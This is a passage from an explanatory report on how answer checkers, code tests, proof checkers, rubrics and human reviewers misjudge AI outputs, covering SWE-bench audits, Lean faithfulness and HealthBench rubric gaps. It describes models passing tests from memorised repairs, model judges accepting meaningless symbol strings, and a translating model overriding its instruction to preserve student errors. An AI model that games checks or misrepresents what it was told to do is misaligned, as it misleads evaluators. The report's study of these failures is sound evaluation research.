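|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mostly string matching) | 0.78–0.92 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.86–0.95 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.88–0.95 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.98 in every case, so an accepted answer almost always matched the key. The average recall of 86% that Huang and colleagues give as their summary for mathematics describes only the VERL checker. The other two missed 7% or 8% of correct answers. All three did much worse outside mathematics, and two of them rejected more correct answers than they accepted. Answers in those subjects are more varied and less structured, so hand-written rules have to cover many more possibilities.

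Math-Verify also accepted a smaller share of correct answers from the two strongest models in the study than from the weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models can solve, and whose answers are harder to match. A rule-based checker may therefore understate a stronger model's lead over a weaker one.

A model judge can recognise many of the equivalences that the rules miss. When Huang and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model the reference answer π/4 and the answer 45°, it converted one into the other and accepted the answer. Across all the answers, though, small general-purpose models accepted no larger a share of the correct ones than Math-Verify did, and the smallest DeepSeek model accepted far fewer, 72% to 78%. Its reasoning sometimes led it to reject answers that were plainly correct.

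Combining the two worked better. In the hybrid version, Math-Verify checks each answer first, and the model judge then checks only the answers Math-Verify didn't accept. With general-verifier, a judge trained for this task, sensitivity in mathematics rose to between 0.98 and 1.00, and precision stayed at 0.98 or above. These totals slightly overstate the model judge's performance, because Math-Verify had already accepted most of the correct answers. Only about one in six of the remaining answers was correct, which lowers precision. Precision on these answers was 0.90 for general-verifier and 0.84 for a general-purpose Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

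Model judges can do much worse on odd outputs than on ordinary answers. Huang and colleagues took 471 problems and replaced the answers with meaningless symbols, such as a lone opening bracket. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge accepted 23% of these, although its precision on ordinary mathematics answers had been at least 0.97. xVerify, a judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted 0.2%.

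#### Correct answers among the rejected

Xu and colleagues looked only at rejected answers. They had a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters answer each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math four times. A rule-based program called Prime Verifier rejected about 226,000 properly boxed answers. The team then had two other models, Qwen2.5-72B and Grok 3 mini, check these, and counted an answer as correct only if both marked it correct. Both did so for 87,000 answers, or 38.5% of those rejected. The team checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found that 199 were correct.

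The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this as over 38% of model-generated responses, but the 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers. Four attempts at 250,000 problems make about a million answers, so the 87,000 are less than 9% of the total. Sensitivity is still no more than about 90%, since at most 774,000 correct answers can have passed. It is probably lower, because the count leaves out answers without a box and correct answers that either judge failed to recognise. The manual check covered only answers that both judges had accepted.

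The most common cause of these false rejections was natural language in the answer or the key. In one case, the key was "Any odd number of participants" and the model had written "odd". Formatting was the second most common cause, and differences in notation were the third, such as an interval in the key and an inequality in the answer. Some of the mismatches that Xu and colleagues list are debatable, such as an answer of 1.3% for a key of 1.27%, which is correct if the question allows rounding but not if it asks for two decimal places. If more rounded answers are counted as correct, the number of false rejections rises even though the checker hasn't changed.

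#### Five hundred MATH problems

Cai and colleagues counted both kinds of error on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, with answers from a Qwen model.

| | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 52 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Model judge | 81 (16.2%) | 168 (33.6%) |

These percentages are shares of all 500 answers. Calculating the share of correct answers that each verifier rejected, or the share of wrong answers that it accepted, requires the number of correct answers, which the comparison doesn't give. But the counts do limit what those rates could be. The model judge accepted 168 wrong answers, so at most 332 of the 500 were correct. Its 81 false rejections are therefore at least 24% of the correct answers, which puts its sensitivity at no more than 0.76. Those 81 rejections also mean that at most 419 answers were wrong, so the judge accepted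 at least 40% of the wrong answers and its specificity was at most 0.60. If both verifiers were tested on the same 500 answers, the rule-based checker's sensitivity was at most 0.84.

This is far worse than the model judges did in the study by Huang and colleagues. One likely reason is that Cai and colleagues' judge didn't have the key. They describe giving it the problem and the solution but don't mention the key, whereas Huang and colleagues always supplied it. Without a key, a judge has to work out whether the answer is right, not just whether two answers match. The outputs in Cai and colleagues' study were also stranger. When asked to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50, the Qwen model copied the problem down incorrectly and then printed a long string of empty boxes. The rule-based checker rejected this output, but the model judge accepted it.

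### When the key is wrong

Even a perfect comparison would reject correct answers when the reference answer is wrong. Most of the figures above don't count these errors because they treat the reference answer as correct. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether an answer matched the reference, and Xin built the rewrites from the reference. Xu and colleagues weren't looking for wrong reference answers, but they mention that their two judges found three.

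Checks of benchmarks have found many errors in their problems and reference answers. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics. Some of those errors may have been in a problem's wording rather than its reference answer, so the share of wrong answers may be lower than 42%. In 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for scientists, examined Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions written by experts. It estimated that published research directly conflicts with the reference answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

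Experts make mistakes on hard questions, and the way organisers choose questions can increase the share with wrong reference answers. Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed. A question with a wrong reference answer passes this filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 100 questions, 5 of them with wrong reference answers, and the models can solve 80% of the other 95. The filter keeps the 19 sound questions that the models can't solve and all 5 faulty ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to 21%.

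As a model improves, correct answers rejected because of wrong keys also make up a larger share of its rejections. If 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, a model that solves half of all questions will have 10 correct answers rejected out of roughly 510 rejections, or 2%. A model that solves 95% will have 19 correct answers rejected out of about 69, or more than a quarter. Someone who reads the second model's failures to learn what it can't do will spend much of the time on questions it got right.

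Auditors can find reference answers that may be wrong by looking first at questions where several strong models agree on a different answer. A person then has to solve the problem or check the source. This is a good way to find slips, but it won't reveal a wrong reference answer that the models also give.

### When the reasoning is wrong

A final-answer check can also accept a correct answer that the model reached by an invalid method. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method also turns 13/34 into 1/4, which is wrong. A checker that compares only final answers would give this student the same mark as one who divided both numbers by 16. The model judge that Xu and colleagues trained to identify correct answers that had been wrongly rejected has the same limit, because it is also given only the final answer.

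In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), Sheng, Lyu and colleagues measured the gap between correct final answers and sound solutions for one kind of problem. Their benchmark, IneqMath, turns inequalities that mathematicians would prove into questions with short answers, such as finding the largest constant for which an inequality always holds. One model judge checks the final answer, and four others check the solution for particular faults, including logical gaps and conclusions drawn from a few convenient examples. A solution counts as correct only if it passes all five checks. Accuracy was up to 65.5 percentage points lower under this standard than with the final-answer check alone, and even OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, scored below 10%.

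A solution can reach the correct final answer without proving it. One example is the problem of finding the largest constant *C* for which *a*² + *b*² ≥ *C* × *ab* holds for all positive *a* and *b*. Setting *a* equal to *b* gives 2*a*² ≥ *C* × *a*², so *C* can't be more than 2. The correct answer is 2, but this argument shows only that no larger constant works. A complete solution must also prove that 2 works when *a* and *b* differ. It does, because *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab* equals (*a* − *b*)², which is never negative.

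This shortcut works unusually well on inequalities because the extreme value so often occurs where the variables are equal. The gap should be smaller for a problem whose answer is a long, irregular number that few invalid arguments would produce. The four step judges are also models and make errors, and newer models may reason more carefully than those of early 2025. For these reasons, the IneqMath figures don't give a general rate at which correct answers rest on bad reasoning, but they do show that final-answer accuracy doesn't measure how often a model can prove what it claims.

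How much the derivation matters depends on what the answer is for. Someone who wants only the value of *C* can use the correct value even if the model guessed it from a special case. A mathematician who plans to reuse the argument, or a student trying to learn from it, needs a valid derivation, and comparing the final answer with an answer key doesn't check for one.

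## When the criterion differs from what was asked

Code tests, proof checkers and rubrics can apply their criterion correctly and still give the wrong verdict when the criterion differs from what the person wanted. The same is true of a final-answer check, which ignores the derivation.

### Four kinds of mismatch

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of a coding benchmark, divides such mismatches into four classes. The table applies each class to the sorting function.

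| Mismatch | What is wrong with the check | Sorting example | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | It insists on one way of meeting the request | The tests call the function by a name that the request never gave | False rejection |
| Too wide | It covers something outside the request | The tests also include lists of words | False rejection |
| Too weak | It leaves out part of the request | None of the lists contains a repeated number | False acceptance |
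| Misleading | It contradicts the request | The request is for ascending order, but the typed answers are in descending order | Both |

Strict and wide tests both reject good outputs, but they need different fixes. A strict test needs rewriting so that it checks only the result, not the method. Fixing a wide test means either removing it or adding the missing requirement to the request. OpenAI called this second problem "wide tests" in an earlier audit and now calls it "underspecified prompts", which places the flaw in the request rather than the test.

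Weak tests account for most of the wrong patches that researchers have found among SWE-bench's passes. Some tasks are also misleading because they suggest a fix that the tests reject. *SWE-Proof* describes one from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A function returns a list of thresholds for a classifier, and the first threshold could be above 1. A user pointed out that no probability is above 1 and suggested capping the thresholds there. The maintainers instead set the first threshold to infinity, reasoning that it isn't a real threshold and only marks the point where the classifier labels nothing as positive. The hidden tests require the list to begin with infinity, so a patch that follows the user's suggestion fails because it puts 1.0 there.

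The maintainers may well have had the better idea. But the model receives only the user's text, so this failure isn't evidence that it can't carry out a request.

### Two tasks that reject correct patches

OpenAI reported its earlier audit, of SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026. Two of its examples show how a good patch fails.

The task pylint-4551 concerns pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in Python code. A user complained that it ignored type hints, notes in the code about what type of value a variable holds. In the user's example, a class takes an argument `a` hinted as a string, and the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the new tests import by name.

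The test file imports `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. If a patch reads type hints correctly but gives its helper another name, or has no helper, the import fails and Python can't load the file. Every test in it then counts as failed, although none of them has checked a diagram.

The other task, sympy-18199, has tests that are too wide. It concerns SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function, which looks for whole numbers *x* such that *x*^*n* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. When *a* is a multiple of *p*, *x* = 0 is always an answer, but the function left it out. For example, 289 is 17 × 17, so the answers for *a* = 289, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17 should include 0.

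SWE-bench's task description covers only the missing zero, but its tests come from the developer's whole pull request, which also fixed two other issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often added the zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

### How common unfair tests are

Both tasks had already passed the screening that produced SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, with three reviewers per task. One task it discusses is scikit-learn-14520. The issue reported that a function ignored one of its options, but the test checked for a warning with the exact wording that scikit-learn's developers had chosen while discussing the fix.

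OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three reviewers reported a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers objected to the tests in 61.1% of tasks and to a vague description in 38.3%, with some overlap. OpenAI expected the rule to discard many sound tasks, but accepted this to be more confident in the rest.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports flaws in the 500 tasks that remained. The auditors selected 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every reported problem. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Of the 138, 35.5% had tests that were too strict, 18.8% had tests that were too wide, and 5.1% had other problems.

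These percentages correspond to 49, 26 and 7 tasks, or 82 in total. If the engineers were right, at least 16.4% of the 500-task benchmark is flawed. This is a minimum because nobody gave the other 362 tasks the same review. The 59.4% can't be extended to all 500 tasks, because tests that reject correct patches should be much more common among tasks that a strong model keeps failing.

How OpenAI chose the tasks also makes the audit a poor way to find weak tests. If a task's tests accept almost anything, a model will pass them repeatedly and the task will never enter the sample. The February results don't list weak tests as a separate class, but this doesn't show that the benchmark has few of them.

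A model that solved every sound task and failed all 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Near that level, further gains increasingly depend on passing tasks that OpenAI considers extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly.

### Passing from memory

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these was django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly request. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

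The projects' repaired code and release notes are on the public internet, where AI developers collect much of their training text, so a model may have been trained on the detail that an issue leaves out. Suppose the tests import a helper function by name, but the issue doesn't give the name, and ten names are equally natural. A model that has never seen the repair will choose the right name one time in ten, however well it programs, while a model that has memorized the repair can choose it every time. The two models then get very different scores for equally good work.

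Memory helps on clear tasks too, but a model can pass those without it. On a task like pylint-4551, a model without it needs a lucky guess or a good sense of how the project's developers name things. A pass may still be the right verdict on the patch, since a patch that contains `get_annotation` can also draw the correct diagram, but it is a mistake to infer the model's skill from that pass.

OpenAI tested how much GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash remembered of SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question them about every task. GPT-5 was given each task's description, reference patch and tests, and had up to 15 turns to draw out details. A model judge rated how much new information each reply contained, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini,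 given little more than a task's identifier, produced the new pattern that Django uses to validate usernames. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

This shows that the models can recall particular repairs, but not how many of their passes depended on recall. OpenAI says it also found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but it doesn't quantify the effect. A later result is consistent with some passes depending on recall. In *SWE-Proof*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed 425 SWE-bench Verified tasks (85.0%) with no special help. Only 418 tasks lie outside OpenAI's 82 flawed ones, so the model must have passed at least seven of those, though it could have done so by memory, guesswork or reading the surrounding code well.

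The 16% estimate could also be too low because of memorization. If o3 had memorized the detail that an unfair test required, it would have solved that task consistently, and the auditors would not have reviewed it.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark whose tasks require much larger code changes. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too.

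An automated filter examined each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the project's code ran tests and studied why attempts had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each task and formed a view from the description, tests and reference patch before seeing the filter's analysis.

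The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

Only the flagged tasks received the deeper review, so the other 445 count as sound in both percentages. If 5% of those were broken, each figure would rise by three percentage points. Estimating the true rate for the whole benchmark would require giving the same review to a random sample of the unflagged tasks.

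The two reviews differed most over weak tests. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks (about 69), and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1% (about 30). One possible reason is that unfair tests are easier to detect from the logs. When an unfair test rejects a sensible patch, the log shows which name or message the test required. But if a wrong patch passes a weak test, the log shows only a pass, so someone has to work out what the test should have checked. The filter also relied partly on records of failures, so it may have missed many tasks whose only fault was a weak test.

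The leading model's headline score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks remain after removing the 200 that the agent-assisted review judged broken, and only 482 after removing the engineers' 249. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 of the tasks the agent-assisted review judged broken and at least 105 of those the engineers did. Some of those passes may be wrong patches that weak tests let through. In others, the model may have correctly guessed or remembered what a strict test required. Weak tests raise the score and overly strict tests lower it, and the score alone can't show which effect is larger.

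### What a proof checker certifies

A test suite covers a finite number of inputs, while a formal proof can cover all of them. Proof therefore seems to fix weak tests at least, and perhaps the whole problem of criteria that differ from what was asked.

To prove a program correct, someone first writes a specification in a formal language. The specification has a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true of the output. A proof checker then confirms that a proof shows the program meets the specification.

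A specification for the sorting function might require the output to be in ascending order and to contain every number in the input and no others. The function that drops repeated numbers meets this specification. Given 3, 1, 3, it returns 1, 3, which is in order and contains the same two numbers, and a proof can establish that it meets the specification for every possible list. A proof checker would accept that proof, although testing the function on ten lists drawn at random from real use would very probably have exposed the fault. The specification should have required each number to appear as often in the output as in the input.

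Mathematicians increasingly use a language called Lean for such proofs. Its kernel, the part that does the checking, accepts a proof only if it follows from Lean's rules. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that this certifies only that the proof establishes a particular formal statement. The kernel doesn't check whether that statement means the same as the problem in English, or whether the original problem made sense.

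### Proofs for real software repairs

*SWE-Proof* is the largest attempt so far to bring formal proof to tasks like those in SWE-bench. It provides a specification and a proven solution for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using three verification tools, Nagini, Velvet and Lean. For a task in which matplotlib cut off part of a histogram, for example, the specification requires the plot's edges to fit tightly around the outermost points.

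Proving anything about a whole codebase would take far too long. The specification therefore covers only the functions that change, and it describes the existing functions they call by means of axioms, which are assumptions that the proof may use without proving them. Language models write all of this, so the researchers put each task through a series of checks, which they call gates:

- The reference solution must pass the verifier, and a version with the original bug must fail.
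- Versions of the solution with one small change, such as a plus turned into a minus, must nearly all fail. Across this benchmark and SWE-bench Pro, the verifier rejected about 99% of some 25,000 such versions.
- Each axiom must hold when a program runs the real function on random and hand-picked inputs.
- The formal solution must agree with the project's repaired code on a large set of generated inputs, usually at least 100,000.
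- Language models playing the part of attackers try to write a wrong program that passes the verifier, and to find correct behaviour that the specification forbids.

The researchers say that no formal guarantee can connect a specification with what someone meant in ordinary language. They aim instead to guarantee that a verified solution, faithfully translated into Python, will pass SWE-bench's hidden tests, so any flaws in those tests also affect the guarantee. For example, the specification for the scikit-learn task has to require infinity, because a specification based on the user's suggestion would accept patches that the tests reject.

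The table shows how Claude Opus 4.8 did on the 500 tasks under different conditions, with a range where the three verification tools gave different results.

| What the model had | What counted as a pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| The issue and the code | Hidden tests | 85.0% |
| The same (same patches) | Hidden tests, then a search for counterexamples | 58.2% |
| A verifier, with a specification the model wrote itself | Hidden tests | 83.8–85.6% |
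| The location of the fix | Hidden tests | 88.2% |
| A verifier and the correct specification | Hidden tests | 94.0–96.2% |

In the counterexample search, a model wrote new tests for each accepted patch and kept only those that the patch failed and the reference patch passed. The search overturned 134 of 425 accepted patches (31.5%), which lowered the pass rate across all 500 tasks by 26.8 percentage points. *SWE-Proof* incorrectly describes that drop as 26.8% of the accepted patches. One appendix describes the search as not yet run, though the main results report it, so these figures need some caution. In a related run where the model also wrote a list of requirements in structured English, the same kind of search overturned 29.0% of accepted patches.

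A correct specification raised the average pass rate across the three tools from 85.0% to 95.1%. Part of that gain came from showing the model which functions matter, and so where to make the change. Giving the model only the location raised the rate to 88.2%, so the rest of the specification, together with the verifier, added about 6.9 points.

Some of this benefit may come from better instructions rather than from thinking formally. With the specification, the model passed at least 470 tasks under every tool, and therefore at least 52 of the 82 that OpenAI judged flawed. The researchers tried to keep the specifications from revealing more than the issue did. They made exceptions for 11 to 37 tasks, depending on the tool, where the tests required something that wasn't in the issue. For those tasks, the specification gave the model information that the issue should have included.

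#### When the model writes the specification

A developer with a new bug has no correct specification to supply. When Opus 4.8 had to write its own specification and prove that its solution met it, its pass rate was no better than without a verifier.

In one experiment, a model that knew where the fix belonged wrote its own specification and a solution to match. The verifier accepted its solutions to all 500 tasks with each of the three tools, but 38 to 51 of the accompanying patches, depending on the tool, failed the hidden tests. Because the model could always produce a successful proof, the proof did not help distinguish good patches from bad ones.

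The researchers also asked for specifications alone and had three model judges audit each one. The judges could run candidate programs through the verifier and test the axioms against real code. On average, only 56% of the specifications passed. The judges checked that a specification didn't exclude inputs the program has to handle, forbid correct behaviour, allow the original bug or another wrong solution, or rely on false axioms. They also checked that it covered all the behaviour the issue calls for, which the researchers call faithfulness.

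Failures of faithfulness were by far the most common, at 42.5%. Another fault, forbidding correct behaviour, affected 13.1% of the specifications, and the other three faults were rare. The models mostly described individual functions well but left some functions out. Like a weak test, an incomplete formal specification can accept a wrong solution. If a repair needs changes in three places and the specification describes only two, a solution can be provably right in those two and wrong in the third.

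Bad specifications were more common alongside bad patches. When the model wrote both, the specification failed the audit in 92% of cases where the patch was wrong and 51% of cases where it was right, so a bad specification is far from proof of a bad patch. The audit's judges are also language models, so their verdicts contain errors too.

Some requests can't be written as this kind of specification. The researchers also tried their method on the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and it failed with every tool on 22 of them. In 16 of these, the developers had only renamed code or moved it to another file, so the old and new versions compute the same values and a specification about values can't distinguish them.

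### Theorems that mean something else

Mathematics has a similar problem when someone translates a question from English into Lean. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three translations of the calculus theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set (such as a closed interval) has a highest value. The first translation is faithful. The second leaves out the condition that the set contains at least one point, which makes the statement false because a function on an empty set has no highest value. The third reverses the order of two phrases, so it requires only that for each point there is some point at least as high, instead of one point at least as high as all the others. This is trivially true because every point is as high as itself.

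Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. A prover would get stuck on the second, which might alert someone to the mistake. The third has a very short proof, which the kernel accepts just as it accepts a proof of the intended theorem.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such faults in five Lean benchmarks, covering 13 released versions and about 10,000 problems. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings and, in 398 cases, showed mechanically that something was wrong, such as a false statement or conditions that could never all hold. These numbers aren't error rates, because many of the versions contain the same problems and a warning may be harmless.

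Many of the warnings concern Lean's arithmetic. Lean gives every operation a result, so for natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0, and 2/0 is also 0. A translator who writes an ordinary subtraction may therefore state a different problem without noticing. A translation can also include conditions that nothing can satisfy. One problem in the benchmark CombiBench required that no number below *N* be a period of a certain sequence, but Lean's definition of a period made that impossible. Any conclusion follows from impossible conditions, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

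Faulty statements can lower or raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements by hand. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too easy can raise scores. An AI system called Aristotle appeared to settle an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the Lean version was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

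The checking itself has occasionally failed too. A bug in older versions of Lean let some proofs appear successful although the kernel had never properly checked them, and at least three proofs claimed for one AI prover depended on the bug. The Lean developers have fixed this error in applying the criterion, but a software update can't fix a statement that means the wrong thing.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reviews all 488 competition problems in miniF2F, one of the most widely used of these benchmarks. The English and Lean versions differed for more than half the problems, often because the Lean version was easier. Sixteen problems could not be proved as written. The paper corrects more than 300 Lean statements.

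The researchers also measured how much the differences affect scores. One model translated the original test problems into Lean, and another, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, tried to prove them. Its success rate was 69.7% when every proof that Lean accepted counted, but 40.2% when the researchers, like an olympiad jury, gave no credit for proofs of drastically simplified problems.

A model judge is not yet a safe substitute for a person who reads both the English problem and its translation. A translation model called Herald made up to 128 attempts at each problem, and an automated judge decided whether the result matched the English. The judge approved about 97%, while human reviewers approved about 66%. But when another translator made a single attempt at each test problem, the model judge was stricter than the humans, approving 58.6% compared with their 88.1%.

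Translation can also repair a mistake that the checker was supposed to find. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%), but for 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). Often the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean can't express that product, so the translating model kept revising until the statement compiled, which corrected the slip even though it had been instructed to preserve the student's mistakes. Lean's kernel then checked the corrected step instead of the student's.

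### Rubrics that leave out an error

Most answers in medicine, law or everyday advice have no tests or formal specification to check them against. A common substitute is a rubric, with a model judge usually deciding whether the answer meets each criterion. Even if the judge is right about every criterion, the total score covers only what whoever wrote the rubric thought to include.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for medical advice. They used three benchmarks, including HealthBench, whose rubrics come from a large panel of clinicians. OpenAI's o3 answered the questions, and another model then inserted one error into each answer without changing anything else. The 13 types of error included a wrong dose, a missed reason not to give a drug, and an invented study. A program and a model judge checked each change, and the benchmark's own grader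 scored both versions of the answer against the same rubric.

Twelve clinical reviewers looked at 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of their reviews, they said the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's treatment. The two reviewers disagreed on almost a third of the pairs, mainly over errors such as overconfidence, which may mislead a patient without changing the treatment.

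The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie, in which the faulty answer scored the same as the original. Each pair counted as 1 if the original won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the faulty answer won, and these values were averaged for each benchmark. A rubric that always caught the error would average 1, and a coin toss would average about 0.5. HealthBench had the highest average, 0.599, which means the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. Because ties were the most common result, they must have made up at least about 40% of HealthBench's pairs.

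Grader errors could also produce ties, so the researchers repeated part of the HealthBench test with two other models as graders. Ties were again the most common result with both. In a separate experiment on 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, they took a set of detailed rubrics and removed the criteria that check specific facts. On the hardest pairs, ties rose from 3.6% to 39%, and the average score fell from 0.792 to 0.662. Both results suggest that the main problem is the content of the rubrics.

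Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors that the rubrics detected least well, although clinicians agreed strongly that these errors could change treatment. An answer that gives a dangerous dose of paracetamol still meets the criterion "recommends paracetamol for the headache". To catch the error, the rubric would have to state the correct dose, and do the same for every other number that an answer might contain. False additions are even harder to catch, because nobody can list them all in advance. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with eleven in HealthBench, did little better than chance.

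One remedy is to add a criterion for each known type of error. On part of HealthBench, this caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of wrong treatments. It works only for errors that someone has thought of. The grader also often marked real studies as invented, especially those that appeared after its training ended.

Farrow and colleagues also tried replacing the fixed list with a model that split each answer into separate claims and searched the web for evidence on each one. On 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties, this method picked out the inserted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. But it also found unsupported claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had checked those answers for errors, so some of these findings may have been correct.

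## What human reviewers can settle

Human reviewers can apply requirements that nobody wrote down, and they can judge an output as a whole. A clinician can object to a dangerous dose that the rubric never mentions, and the maintainer of a software project can reject a clumsy patch that passes every test.

No two reviewers have exactly the same unwritten requirements, and a reviewer can misjudge an output even by her own standard. People who need a dependable verdict therefore usually ask several reviewers and follow a procedure for combining their answers.

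### How adjudication works

The details vary, but a careful adjudication usually goes like this:

1. The organisers write guidelines and have the reviewers practise on a few examples.
2. At least two reviewers rate each output separately, ideally without knowing who or what produced it.
3. A rule such as a majority vote or an average combines the ratings.
4. Outputs on which the reviewers disagree go to a discussion or to a more senior person, whose decision becomes the label.

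Reviewers need to rate outputs independently because a reviewer who has seen a colleague's verdict may follow it. Two matching verdicts would then carry little more information than one.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) used experts to grade how models answer questions about politics and current events. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals first set the standards in interviews. Subject specialists then rated outputs independently, and the senior group decided contested cases. Early disagreements also showed where the guidelines were unclear, so the team could revise them.

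Guidelines can make it easier for reviewers to agree by narrowing the question. When the NewsBench specialists checked factual claims, they marked a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicted it. They marked all other claims "true", including ambiguous ones. Two people can apply that rule consistently, but "true" then includes claims that nobody has confirmed.

The rule for combining verdicts also affects which errors get through. Suppose each reviewer accepts 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent.

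| Rule | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 30% |
| Majority of three | 97% | 22% |
| All three must accept | 73% | 3% |

A majority vote of three reviewers makes them a little less likely to accept bad outputs or reject good ones. Requiring all three to accept catches nearly every bad output but rejects more than a quarter of the good ones. OpenAI used that kind of rule for SWE-bench Verified, removing a task if even one reviewer raised a serious objection.

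### Agreement beyond chance

Organisers often report how often their reviewers agreed. That percentage can be high even when the reviewers have little in common, because two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time by accident. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each accepts an item. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

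Suppose two raters each accept 90 of 100 outputs and agree on 86.

| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater accepts | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| First rater rejects | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

By chance, both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of outputs and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. It is low because each rater rejected ten outputs, but only three of those were the same. If the review is meant to catch bad outputs, kappa describes these raters much better than their 86% agreement does.

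Kappa depends on the mix of outputs as well as on the raters. Two raters who each accept half the outputs and agree on 86% have a kappa of 0.72. Comparing kappas from batches with very different acceptance rates can therefore mislead.

Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction and can handle more than two raters and ordered scales. In one NewsBench task, specialists sorted the sources that models cited into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial. Alpha was 0.74 with the first guidelines and 0.82 with the revised ones. Experts who hadn't helped revise the guidelines then reached 0.83 on new sources, so the improvement wasn't limited to the people who had discussed the wording.

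A second task was to flag media under state control. Agreement was 0.93 on the sources used to refine the guidelines but 0.69 on the new ones. The guidelines count RT and Al Jazeera as state-controlled and treat the BBC as an independent broadcaster with state funding. High agreement would show that experts apply this rule the same way, but it would give someone who draws the line elsewhere no reason to change their mind.

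### When more reviewers help

Adding reviewers, like repeating a check, helps when the mistakes differ. Suppose each reviewer accepts 30 of every 100 bad patches, including the same 20 with a security fault that none of them has learned to recognise. A majority vote of eleven reviewers would then accept about 20 bad patches, compared with about 8 if their mistakes were independent. A majority vote of a thousand would still accept 20. Adding one reviewer with different training would help more than adding ten with the same training.

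A simple vote also gives a careless reviewer as much weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published what became the classical method for estimating each rater's error rates without an answer key. For accept-or-reject verdicts, it works as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional label.
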